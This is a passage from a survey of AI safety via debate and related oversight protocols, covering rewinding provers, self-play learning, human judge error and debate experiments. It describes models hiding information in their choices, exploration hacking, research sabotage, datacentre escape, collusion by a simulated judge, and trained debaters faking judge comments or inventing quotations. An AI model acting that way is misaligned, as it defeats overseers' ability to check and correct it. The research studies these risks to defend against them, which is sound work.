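Chiesa and Liu (2020) had already proved similar limits for probabilistic proofs relative to several natural oracles. They were interested in programs that use cryptographic hash functions and digital signatures, which engineers redesign to suit the available proof systems. Their results are strong evidence that this redesign is unavoidable. Nobody can redesign human judgement this way, so a single-prover protocol must restrict the computations it covers or assume some structure in the oracle.

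### Spot-checking a robust computation

Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. If one answer determines the next question, they recompute the later questions whenever an answer changes, and count an answer as wrong only if it is wrong for the question actually asked.

Suppose a review of a long contract consists of 10,000 questions and recommends approval if more than half of the answers are favourable. The correct verdict is rejection, and it would stay the same even if 1,000 answers were wrong, so ε is 10%. To get the contract approved, Alice has to give more than 1,000 false answers. If the judge asks people 44 of the questions, chosen at random, the probability that Alice answered none of those 44 falsely is below 1%.

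When only human labour is scarce, this is almost the whole protocol. Alice writes down all 10,000 answers, the judge's computer runs the review using them, and people check 44 of them. Most of Chen and colleagues' work is on reducing the judge's computation, so that the judge doesn't have to read the list or run the review.

The single-prover check uses an interactive proof of proximity, in which a checker reads only a few places in a long text. The checker must reject, with high probability, any text that differs from every acceptable text in more than a fraction ε of its places. Here the text is the true list of questions and answers, and a list is acceptable if it leads to approval. When the correct verdict is rejection, robustness guarantees that the true list is far enough from every acceptable list for the checker to reject it with high probability.

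A proof of proximity normally assumes that the checker can look at the text directly. Here only Alice has the list, and she might misreport it. If no question depends on an earlier answer, the protocol has three steps:

1. Alice and the judge run the proof of proximity, which ends with the judge naming the places it wants to read.
2. Alice sends the question and answer at each place, and a human checks every answer.
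3. Alice proves that these are the questions the review would ask, using the single-prover method of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum.

That method relies on algebra that fails with an oracle. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by applying the algebra only to the ordinary program around the human answers, which everyone can inspect.

### Checksums and hashes

The third step fails when questions depend on earlier answers. In the caffeine meta-analysis, people first decide which studies to keep, and later questions concern only those studies. Proving that a later question is the right one therefore involves human judgement again.

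Chen and colleagues run one proof of proximity for each level of questions, starting from the last. But each proof tolerates a few errors, so several slightly false lists of kept studies might pass, each leading to different later questions. Alice could switch between these lists depending on what the judge asks.

To prevent this, Alice has to send a checksum for each level at the start. A checksum is a string computed from the list so that no two lists close to the true one have the same checksum. The check digit of a book's ISBN works similarly, since changing any one of the other digits changes the check digit. Once Alice has sent her checksums, at most one list close to the true one matches the checksum at each level, even if she has unlimited computing power.

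However, the checksums can be very long. For ℓ questions of m bits each, Chen and colleagues suggest a length of 4εℓm log ℓ bits. With 10,000 questions of 4,000 bits and ε = 10%, that is about 213 million bits, while the whole list of questions is only 40 million bits, so the judge would read less by reading the list. Lowering ε to 0.1% reduces each checksum to about 2 million bits but requires a hundred times as many human answers, because the number of answers grows in proportion to 1/ε.

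A second protocol for robust computations replaces the checksums with a cryptographic hash. Alice condenses her list into a short code that lets her reveal single entries later, each with a short proof that it was on the list. She uses Kilian's 1992 method to prove that she knows a list that matches the code and leads to the claimed output. The judge then has her reveal 2/ε random entries and asks people about them.

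With ε = 10%, the check takes 20 human answers, and a lying prover passes about 12% of the time. Chen and colleagues prove a looser bound of 50%. The judge has little to read, but the guarantee only covers lying provers that can't find two lists with the same code.

### Oracles that are polynomials

Chen and colleagues' other approach works for fragile computations too, but requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial over a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. It relies on the fact that two different polynomials of degree k agree at no more than k points, so in a large field they differ almost everywhere.

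Alice constructs a polynomial G whose values at 1, 2, 3 and so on encode the questions, and a polynomial F that encodes the answers. If she is honest, F(z) equals the oracle's answer to G(z) at every point z, including points that correspond to no question in the computation. She commits to both polynomials and proves that the computation gives the claimed output with these questions and answers. The judge then picks a random point u, has Alice reveal F(u) and G(u), and checks with a single query that the oracle's answer to G(u) is F(u).

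Suppose the computation makes a million oracle queries and the oracle has degree 100, so F has degree at most 100 million. In a field with 2¹²⁸ elements, a single wrong answer in the list goes unnoticed with probability below one in 10³⁰, unless Alice breaks the cryptography. However, an honest Alice may need 100 million oracle queries to construct F.

This doesn't work for human judgement, because G(u) is almost never a question a person could understand. Chen and colleagues suggest databases as an application, since a standard construction extends any database to a low-degree polynomial. But the value of that polynomial at a random point is a weighted sum of all the database's entries, so someone the judge trusts has to process the entire database to answer its single query. Chen and colleagues present the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could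 learn.

### Rewinding the model

In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan and colleagues rely on the developer's control of the machine the model runs on. The developer can save the model's state, ask it a question, restore the saved state and ask a different one. The restored model has no trace of the earlier question. Cross-examination in debate uses copies of a debater in a similar way, but here there is no opponent, and the judge asks the questions.

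Formally, a rewindable prover is a function from the messages it has received to its next reply, and the judge can evaluate it on any sequence of messages. Its answer after a rewind can't depend on anything the judge asked in another branch.

Restoring Alice to an earlier state replaces the cryptographic code. In many efficient proof systems, the prover writes a long text and the verifier reads only a few symbols of it. Here, the judge restores Alice to the moment when she had just settled on a text, asks for one symbol, and repeats this for each symbol it needs. She has no memory of the earlier questions, so she cannot adapt her answers to them. Her answers then behave like a text written in advance, even if she never wrote it down.

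In Guan and colleagues' protocol, Alice first chooses a list of oracle answers and the value of every step in the computation. She encodes these with an error-correcting code, which spreads each piece of information over many symbols, and proves that the encoded computation leads to the claimed output. The judge then picks random oracle questions, recovers them and their answers from the encoding with Alice's help, and asks people the questions.

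One run accepts a false output with probability at most 1/3 and needs about 1.8/ε human answers, or 18 when ε is 10%. Five runs reduce that probability to below 1% and need 90 answers. An honest Alice does work proportional to the length of the original computation. The judge must process the instructions once in advance, which takes about as long as running them, but it can reuse the result for every contract it reviews under those instructions.

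The complexity bounds below leave out logarithmic factors and factors that depend on question length or cryptographic security. The computation has an input of length n, an output of length m, and ℓ oracle questions in d levels. Its depth D is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step depends on the one before. The acceptable error is 2^(−σ), except in the hash protocol, where the error is at most 1/2 per run, and the polynomial protocol, where it is negligible.

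| Protocol | Judge's time | Judge's queries | Rounds | Sound against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, independent questions | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | σ/ε | D | unlimited cheaters |
| Robust, d levels of questions | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | σd/ε | dD | unlimited cheaters |
| Robust, with a hash | 1/ε + n | 1/ε | constant | polynomial-time cheaters |
| Polynomial oracle | n | 1 | log n | polynomial-time cheaters |
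| Robust, with rewinding | σ(n + m + 1/ε), after preprocessing | σ/ε | σ log(size of the computation) | unlimited cheaters that the judge can rewind |

Guan and colleagues consider it risky to rely on cryptography when supervising AI. They cite recent AI-discovered results, still under review, that would weaken elliptic-curve cryptography. Their protocol doesn't use cryptography, but its guarantee fails if Alice can keep notes somewhere the judge doesn't rewind along with her. This is hard to prevent when a model has files, tools or internet access. A language model would also run a program to do the encoding, so the judge would have to rewind that program too.

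Rewinding doesn't make fragile computations checkable either. If a contract has one ambiguous clause among 1,000, every restored copy of Alice can say that clause is clear.

Rewinding is closely related to proofs with several provers who cannot talk to each other. Unlike debaters, these provers may all be on the same side and lying. Any such proof also works with one rewindable prover and the same error. Converting a rewinding proof to two provers weakens the guarantee, because the judge can compare their answers on only one random question. If the judge asks 100 questions in a rewinding proof with an error of 1/3, the two-prover version is only guaranteed to reject a false claim 0.7% of the time.

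### What the rewinding experiments measured

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. For the oracle, they trained a small classifier that receives only six pixels of an image, like the judge in Irving and colleagues' 2018 debate experiment. The classifier identified the digit correctly for 59.4% of random six-pixel views. The computation queried it on many views of one image and took a majority vote on whether the image showed a given digit.

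The judge needed a median of 74 to 80 oracle answers as the number of views ranged from 256 to 67 million, with an error below one in a trillion. With 67 million views, the judge finished in about an eighth of the time that direct evaluation took. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation. In these timings, every oracle answer is a table lookup. With a slower oracle, the judge would save time even on much smaller computations.

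The test shows that the protocol runs as designed, but not that it is useful for this task. Guan and colleagues point out that the judge could have estimated the majority from about as many random views without a prover. They also selected 50 images whose majority would stay the same even if an eighth of the answers were wrong. They didn't test a case where the protocol would be needed, which is when the computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions.

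A second experiment compared rewinding with Flock, a cryptographic proof system for ordinary computations. With the same underlying proof, the rewinding prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster than Flock's. It skips the hashing, and it can work at a lower security level because a cheater gets one attempt per run instead of unlimited attempts in private.

### How well robustness fits human judgement

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that one mistake can reverse doesn't mean much. They suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

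Repeating each question can add little robustness. Suppose a contract passes only if all 1,000 clauses are clear, and the instructions put each clause to 101 readers and take the majority answer. Changing 51 of the 101,000 answers can still reverse the verdict, so the verdict is guaranteed to hold only if no more than about 0.05% of the answers are wrong. Adding readers doesn't raise this percentage, because half the votes on one clause are always about 1/2,000 of the total. A judge would need about 9,100 human answers to catch a lie with 99% probability, while asking one reader about each clause takes only 1,000. Chen and colleagues leave open how to formalise the idea that redundancy makes tasks robust.

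Their definition also requires the output to be robust for every possible input. Even a majority vote fails this if some contract splits the vote almost evenly. Guan and colleagues require robustness only for the input under review, which is more realistic, but the judge may not know whether the condition holds. Suppose 4,990 of 10,000 answers are favourable and Alice claims 5,001. She needs only 11 false answers, and 44 random checks would catch her about 5% of the time. In the simple version, the judge's computer reads the whole list, so it could prevent this by requiring a wide margin in the answers Alice reports.

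All these protocols also assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. If 5% of readers disagree with each of Alice's correct answers, she passes 44 checks only about 10% of the time. The judge could allow some disagreement, but would then need more checks. If people also agree with 5% of her false answers, the judge would need a little over 200 checks to tell an honest list from one with 10% false answers and be right 99% of the time in either case.

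Random checks tolerate a prover's occasional mistakes better than a debate with Bob does. An honest Alice who answers 10,000 questions with 99.99% accuracy will probably lose a debate to a strong Bob, but she passes 44 random checks 99.6% of the time. If the verdict is robust, her mistakes don't change it.

### Where a second debater still helps

When the output depends on every answer, an honest Bob can reduce the judge's work in a way that no single prover can. Debate also has a protocol that allows for random human judgement, unlike the single-prover protocols.

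A developer could also combine the two approaches. Alice would write the transcript, Bob could dispute a step, and people would check some random answers whether or not Bob objected. An honest Bob would protect fragile verdicts, and the random checks would still protect robust ones if Bob stayed silent, as long as the judge's computer reran the rest of the computation.

The single-prover protocols require the judge to have complete instructions for the task, even if it can't carry them out. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do when nobody can write such instructions. In the recursive debates, Alice proposes how to split each claim as the debate goes on, so she develops only the part under discussion. In the earlier tree with three levels of 99 sub-claims, a single prover would have to work out all 970,299 answers at the bottom before people checked about 900 of them. With sub-claims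 chosen by sensitivity, Alice needs only about 80,000 answers because of the recursion, not because of Bob.

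## From the theorems to trained models and human judges

The theorems describe players who follow a prescribed strategy, but a developer can't directly install that strategy in a language model. The usual plan is self-play, in which one model argues both sides of many debates and is trained using a judge's verdicts as the reward. Even if honesty is the best strategy, training may not find it. The people who judge the debates may also make mistakes, while the theorems assume an oracle that is always correct.

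### Learning to debate by self-play

A twenty-word reply takes about 1,000 bits to write down, so a debater chooses among up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible replies. Standard algorithms for learning a game keep a running score for every move, which is impossible with this many moves. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies how well a player can learn without keeping all these scores.

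The measure of learning here is regret, the difference between what a player won over T games and what the best single move would have won if played every time. In a zero-sum game, if both players' regret per game shrinks to zero, their average behaviour approaches an equilibrium.

In their model, a player can use a best-response oracle, which takes all the opponent's past moves and returns the move that would have scored best against them. This isn't enough for efficient learning, because Hazan and Koren showed earlier that the regret can still be of order √N, where N is the number of moves. For twenty-word replies, √N is 2⁵⁰⁰. One reason is that an opponent can anticipate a player who always responds to the past, as in rock-paper-scissors.

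The remedy is to add a random bonus to each move before the oracle picks the best one. A known algorithm then keeps total regret to about √(T ln N) over T debates with N possible replies. For replies of 1,000 bits, ln N is about 693, so the average regret per debate falls to 0.01 after about seven million debates, ignoring constants. The nine-level example of prover-estimator debate required players within about 0.00001 of equilibrium. At the same rate, that precision would take about seven trillion debates, and the prover-estimator theorem concerns a different kind of equilibrium.

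Most of the difficulty is now in the oracle, which has to find the best of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ replies in a single step. No known system can do this if the best reply is a factor of RSA-2048. Chen, Chen and their co-authors see the oracle as a natural model of access to an AI agent. This view seems fair for replies that a good AI system can find, but it takes for granted much of what a developer would want to find out about training.

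They also ran a small experiment in which GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge on 100 reading-comprehension questions. Only the debaters could see the passage. They added noise to the scores that the debaters received, let the debaters choose their words with some randomness, or did both. Doing both gave more correct verdicts than doing neither, with p = 0.045 on a one-sided test. This is weak evidence because doing both was the best of three variants. The model's weights never changed, so the experiment tested randomness within a debate, not whether training finds an honest strategy.

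### Debaters who do not know the judge

In that model the payoffs are fixed, and the debaters never have to work out what convinces the judge. Working that out is the central problem in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026). In each round, Alice proposes a yes or no answer to a new question, the debaters exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters never see the correct answer, and at the start they know only a set of possible judges that includes the real one. Lechner and colleagues count the rounds in which Alice proposes a wrong answer.

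One of their examples has one question and two possible arguments. If Alice uses the decisive argument, the judge reaches the correct answer whatever Bob replies. If she uses the weak one, the judge adopts whichever answer Bob's reply supports. Alice starts with a random answer and a random argument, and tries another combination only when she loses. A quarter of the time, she starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If Bob always replies in her favour, she then wins every round and never learns that she is wrong.

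This Bob is optimal by a worst-case standard, even though he looks absurd. Every Bob loses every round against an Alice who always uses the decisive argument, so all Bobs score the same by this standard. Lechner and colleagues therefore leave out the rounds Bob could not have won and measure his regret on the rest. A Bob with no regret always contradicts Alice, who then makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. More generally, the number of mistakes is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets.

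Ordinary reinforcement learning would probably avoid this failure, because Bob would get more reward for contradicting a weak argument than for supporting it. Another of their examples is a bigger problem for debate. Opposing debaters who each minimise their worst-case regret can still be wrong in half of all rounds, however long they train, while two debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake.

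For cooperating debaters who don't use randomness, Lechner and colleagues find the exact limit on mistakes that the best strategy can guarantee. This limit, which they call the debate learning dimension, is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force by choosing the questions and verdicts, as long as at least one possible judge could have given all those verdicts. The debaters never learn the correct answers, so they have to keep track of how many mistakes they would have made under every judge still possible.

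Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore training with cooperating models, but their cooperating debaters both have the goal of finding the truth. Irving and colleagues proposed debate for systems that may not have that goal. The result shows that learning through an adversarial game can be slow, but it doesn't show that cooperation would be safe.

### Predicting what people would say

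In practice, debaters replace the oracle with their own predictions of what people would say, and two copies of a model tend to make the same wrong predictions.

Suppose the model wrongly predicts that readers would call clause 7 of a contract clear. Alice writes "clear". Bob makes the same prediction and doesn't dispute it, so the judge doesn't ask any readers. The verdict is wrong even though neither debater has lied. Training can correct this if Bob sometimes disputes such a clause by chance and wins, but he has little reason to dispute it if he expects to lose.

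Random checks of undisputed steps would reveal such errors if they were common, but would probably miss a single wrong prediction that decides the verdict.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a model simulates the human judge, so there may be no person to ask after training. The developer then has to show that people judge well and that the simulation matches them. Buhl and colleagues worry most that the model could deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the system it is judging. They would try to rule this out by testing whether the model is capable of such deception, but leave open whether this would still work for a very capable judge.

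### Errors that people share

A judge can measure random disagreement between people by asking more of them, and the protocol with stated probabilities relies on this. But asking more people doesn't help when most of them share the same mistake. If 60% of people are wrong about a question, one randomly chosen person is right 40% of the time, while the majority answer among 101 people is right only about 2% of the time.

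Wrong verdicts can also cause disproportionately many mistakes during training. An ordinary learner that sees the answer after every question, with k of those answers wrong, can keep its own mistakes to about k over a long run. Lechner and colleagues show that for every d, there are sets of possible judges for which learning from debate makes d mistakes unavoidable when the verdicts are reliable, but on the order of k · d mistakes unavoidable when k verdicts are corrupted. With d = 10 and 1% of verdicts corrupted, the debaters could be wrong on about 10% of questions, ignoring constants.

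In a simpler example, each question has four possible debates, and the judge reaches the correct verdict in three of them. The debaters don't know which one misleads the judge, but they can learn the answer by trying debates at random, because three quarters of the verdicts are correct. If the verdict is also wrong in a third of the rounds, whichever debate takes place, the share of correct verdicts falls to 3/4 × 2/3, or half, and the verdicts contain no information about the answer. These are worst-case constructions, and an error rate of a third is high, but they show that a judge's errors can combine with the weak points of a debate instead of just adding to them.

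In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct mistaken beliefs. They ran five experiments with 507 people in total, on scientific and technological topics that few people know well. About half of the judges began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic airliners never existed. Someone who believes this is more likely to accept the false statement that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research on supersonic flight. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, one arguing for the true statement and the other for the false one, with three turns each and up to 100 words per turn.

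Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but they still chose the wrong one of two statements more than 40% of the time. When a single model argued for an assigned answer, which could be false, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a statistically significant change. On related questions, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4% after debate, but with p = 1.0 this is no evidence that the benefit carried over, as Carro and colleagues report it did.

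Debate had mixed results when language models were the judges. When no one tried to give the judges false beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant.

Carro and colleagues cite Irving and AISI for the suggestion to use several judges, and Voudouris and colleagues (2026), who show in theoretical work that systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win and argue that diverse juries might help. In Carro and colleagues' own tests, weighted voting among human judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. None of the methods significantly helped panels of language models. When the models on a panel were all alike and discussed the question, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The opposite happened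 on diverse panels.

These experiments are relevant to the assumption that human judgement is right, but they don't test it in the form the theorems require. The participants read a whole exchange and chose a side, whereas in the theoretical protocols a person answers one narrow question at the end, which leaves less room for rhetoric. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) studies whether deliberately introduced rhetorical strategies give one side an advantage when the correct answer is known. Its conclusion, stated in the title, is a warning mainly for debates in which the judge weighs the arguments as a whole.

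A narrow question can still be one that people reliably get wrong. Alice may be able to steer the debate towards such a question if she proposes the solution or chooses how to split a claim, but not if fixed instructions determine every question.

Limiting how much a conclusion depends on a few sub-claims gives some protection here too. In the example with 99 papers and a cap of 4, Alice had to claim support from at least 66, of which at least 17 were false. If people would mistakenly confirm just one of those 17, Bob still has a 16/66 chance of picking an answer that people would recognise as false. Alice is safe only if people are wrong about all 17. In an argument where every part is necessary, a single shared human error may be enough to make her safe. The protection is much weaker if one misconception makes people misjudge all 17 papers.

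Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of making debate work. They suggest giving judges better tools, finding out which kinds of judges do best, and letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. Blocking would need strict limits, because a dishonest debater could block the question that would expose a lie.

### Choosing among correct answers

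A question may have many correct answers, and a correct answer may have many honest arguments for it. Debate doesn't determine which of these a model chooses. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater, Alice, can show that it is while selecting evidence that subtly suggests neglected maintenance is the cause. The question wasn't about the cause, and if her opponent Bob is honest, he has no false statement to dispute.

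They calculate how much hidden information Alice can convey in the protocol with stated probabilities. Suppose she knows the answer to some unrelated yes-or-no question. She raises every probability in the debate by a small amount Δ if that answer is yes, and lowers every probability by Δ if it is no. When Δ is below 1/(16d), her chance of winning against an honest Bob stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the machine M accepts. But the transcript reveals at least a constant multiple of

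h · min{1, Δ²T}

bits about the hidden answer, where h is how uncertain it was beforehand, measured in bits. This holds if every step has a probability between 1% and 99%. The formula reflects the fact that it takes about 1/Δ² tosses to notice that a coin has a bias of Δ.

For K = 1, d is 150, so Alice can shift each probability by up to about 0.04 percentage points. At that rate, the transcript reveals a substantial part of the hidden answer only after roughly 5.8 million steps. With 1,000 judgements, Δ²T is less than 0.0002, so this kind of leak matters little for a contract review, but it could matter for records that a company reuses over a long period.

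Choosing between correct solutions can convey far more. Holland and colleagues illustrate this with a search for any marked entry in a large array. A program can favour the first or second half of the array, depending on a hidden bit. Every answer it returns is correct, but its position reveals something about the bit. Similarly, a coding model could choose the working designs that are hardest to monitor and still win every debate about whether its code works.

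As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob object to the average error over the last W rounds, so he can catch a steady shift of 1/(d√W), which is about 0.007 percentage points for W = 10,000. An honest Alice still wins with probability at least 60%, while an Alice with a shift that large wins with probability at most 1/150. However, the judge has to check the whole window, which would take about 200 billion answers if it used the printed sample of 19.9 million in every round. Alice could also keep the average error close to zero by raising and lowering her probabilities in a pattern that only the intended reader knows. Holland and colleagues claim only to limit the steady shift they studied.

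Buhl and colleagues mention a similar gap. A research paper can contain only true statements and still mislead through its framing, and many choices that each look harmless can add up to serious harm. They hope that debating each action, as well as the finished paper, will catch some of these problems. They were also working on "unexploitable search", which is meant to address such errors.

### Where the theorems enter a safety case

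A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. Developers send a question to an offline datacentre, where the agent works for about 12 hours and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The main danger in the sketch is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by returning false results.

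The argument has four main claims. The table shows how far the theorems support each of them.

| Claim | What the theorems contribute | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the model close to an equilibrium | A proof that efficient players at equilibrium exist | Evidence that training finds them |
| Near equilibrium, the model is nearly always correct | A proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as expanding the entire argument | Evidence that the entire argument leads to true answers and is stable |
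| The error rate stays low in use | Nothing | Evidence that continued training works |
| The remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm | Nothing | Limits on what a few bad actions can do |

Buhl and colleagues wrote the sketch in May 2025, shortly before the release of prover-estimator debate, and left that protocol's proofs to be added later. Theorems proved since then provide them for stable arguments. The sensitivity-based protocol also makes the first claim somewhat easier to support, since an honest debater no longer needs to tailor a strategy to the opponent.

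The largest gap in the first claim is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, Bob might never point out a certain kind of flaw because he doesn't want people to learn about it. His reward would level off, so training would appear to have converged. One proposed test is to keep training Bob against a fixed Alice and see whether her reward drops. This would reveal whether Alice had been holding back, but only if Bob really tried to beat her. Buhl and colleagues say they don't currently know how to get robust guarantees. They also provide no evidence that exploration hacking is the main way training could fail.

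The second claim depends on a computation that nobody can run. It would expand every argument and counterargument, and ask a simulated human every question left at the end. The proofs show that debate approximates this computation, not that its answers are true. Some true claims, such as a researcher's sense that a plan is promising, may have no usable step-by-step argument. A false argument may also rely on the kind of ambiguity that cross-examination exposes, and Buhl and colleagues say that prover-estimator debate doesn't prevent this. They also leave the evidence for stability blank.

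Debates continue once the system is in use. A simulated judge evaluates every action, and the developer regularly retrains the model on the results. The finished paper has to pass several debates in a row. If a false paper had an independent 10% chance of passing each debate, it would pass five in a row once in 100,000 times. But if it passes because it exploits a weakness in the judge, the debates are not independent. It will probably pass all five, so repeating the debate adds little.

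The fourth claim needs a setting in which a small number of mistakes can't do much damage, so the argument fails where a single action can cause a disaster. Prover-estimator debate's guarantee is an average one, which suits such a setting. With ε = 1%, the theorem allows up to 5% of answers to be wrong. If an agent takes 5,000 actions and the same rate applies to them, as many as 250 could be bad, so the argument holds only if sabotage needs more than 250 bad actions to succeed. The developer has to establish this by studying the setting, because the theorems don't limit which actions are bad or how well they work together.

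Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet make a strong safety argument along these lines. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for paying too little attention to hazards over a system's whole life, which older safety-critical industries routinely consider. The debate sketch does cover training and checks during use, but of the three threats it identifies, it works through only one, and not malicious code or the agent's escape from the datacentre.

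### Experiments with language models

There appears to be no published test of doubly-efficient or sensitivity-based debate with language models. The closest to a test of prover-estimator debate is Guan and Hou's report of agents that settled into degenerate strategies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' *Debate is efficient with your time* lists as open problems whether debates between real models need as few queries as the theory predicts, and which of the theoretical protocols work in practice.

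Most experiments have used a simpler form of debate, in which two models exchange a few arguments and a judge reads them. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped weaker judges when only the debaters could read the source text. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that, without this advantage, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone. Neither study trained debaters through self-play or used a recursive protocol, so they provide little evidence about the theorems.

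*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports what is probably the strongest training experiment so far. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a judge model's verdicts serve as the reward. Reward hacking means learning to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task.

A team at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The model played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who wrote a critique, using a different prompt for each. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed unchanged throughout. It voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The team used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

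When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to fool the judge by inserting fake comments from the judge or from Bob. By 30% of the way through training, she did this about 90% of the time. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy held steady. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% for a model rewarded directly for correct answers.

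The stability matters more than the two-point gain. In tasks where nobody knows the right answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays at its peak accuracy is much safer than one that has to be stopped at the right moment.

The experiment gives some evidence about whether self-play settles down. Kenton and colleagues let versions of Alice and Bob from different stages of training play each other. Bob improved for about the first quarter of training and Alice for about the first 40%. After that, neither improved consistently, and there was no clear cycling. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they had reached the equilibrium of the theorems, because two players can stop improving when neither has discovered a better strategy.

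Bob did not become honest during training. His prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, but his reward depended on the judge rejecting them, and by the end he rarely conceded. He often pointed out real gaps, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems. When the experimenters weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answers to under fifty words, Bob invented quotations and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply to the critique made the weakened judge more reliable.

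Without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long critiques. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept him from explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained with debate will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. This supports the narrow role that the theoretical protocols give the judge. If Bob had to name one step, and the judge checked only that step against the text, a player who invented a quotation would lose.

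In another test, Kenton and colleagues gave Bob correct labels during training, and he quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. But when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly. The theorems assume that a debater who has found the false step can win by pointing to it, whereas convincing this judge took a different skill from knowing the truth.

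Other recent experiments mostly support the view that the quality of the critic matters. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on easier mathematics problems and found that solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Gould and colleagues (2026), who imitated training by choosing the best of several attempts, found that a critique improved accuracy but that optimising the critic through self-play added little. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that debate without training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. That fits the theory, in which an honest Bob must be able to recognise a false claim, but it doesn't test whether he can do so after Alice has split her argument into many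 parts.

None of these experiments measures stability or the number of human answers a debate needs. Buhl and colleagues point out that most earlier experiments also used the same reading-comprehension dataset and went through few levels of argument. They want to know whether obfuscated arguments appear in training and whether instability is a real problem. A direct test could use questions whose entire tree of sub-claims the experimenters can work out. They could then calculate how sensitive each conclusion is, count how often a trained Alice answers sub-claims correctly, and check whether Bob catches her as often as the theorem predicts.
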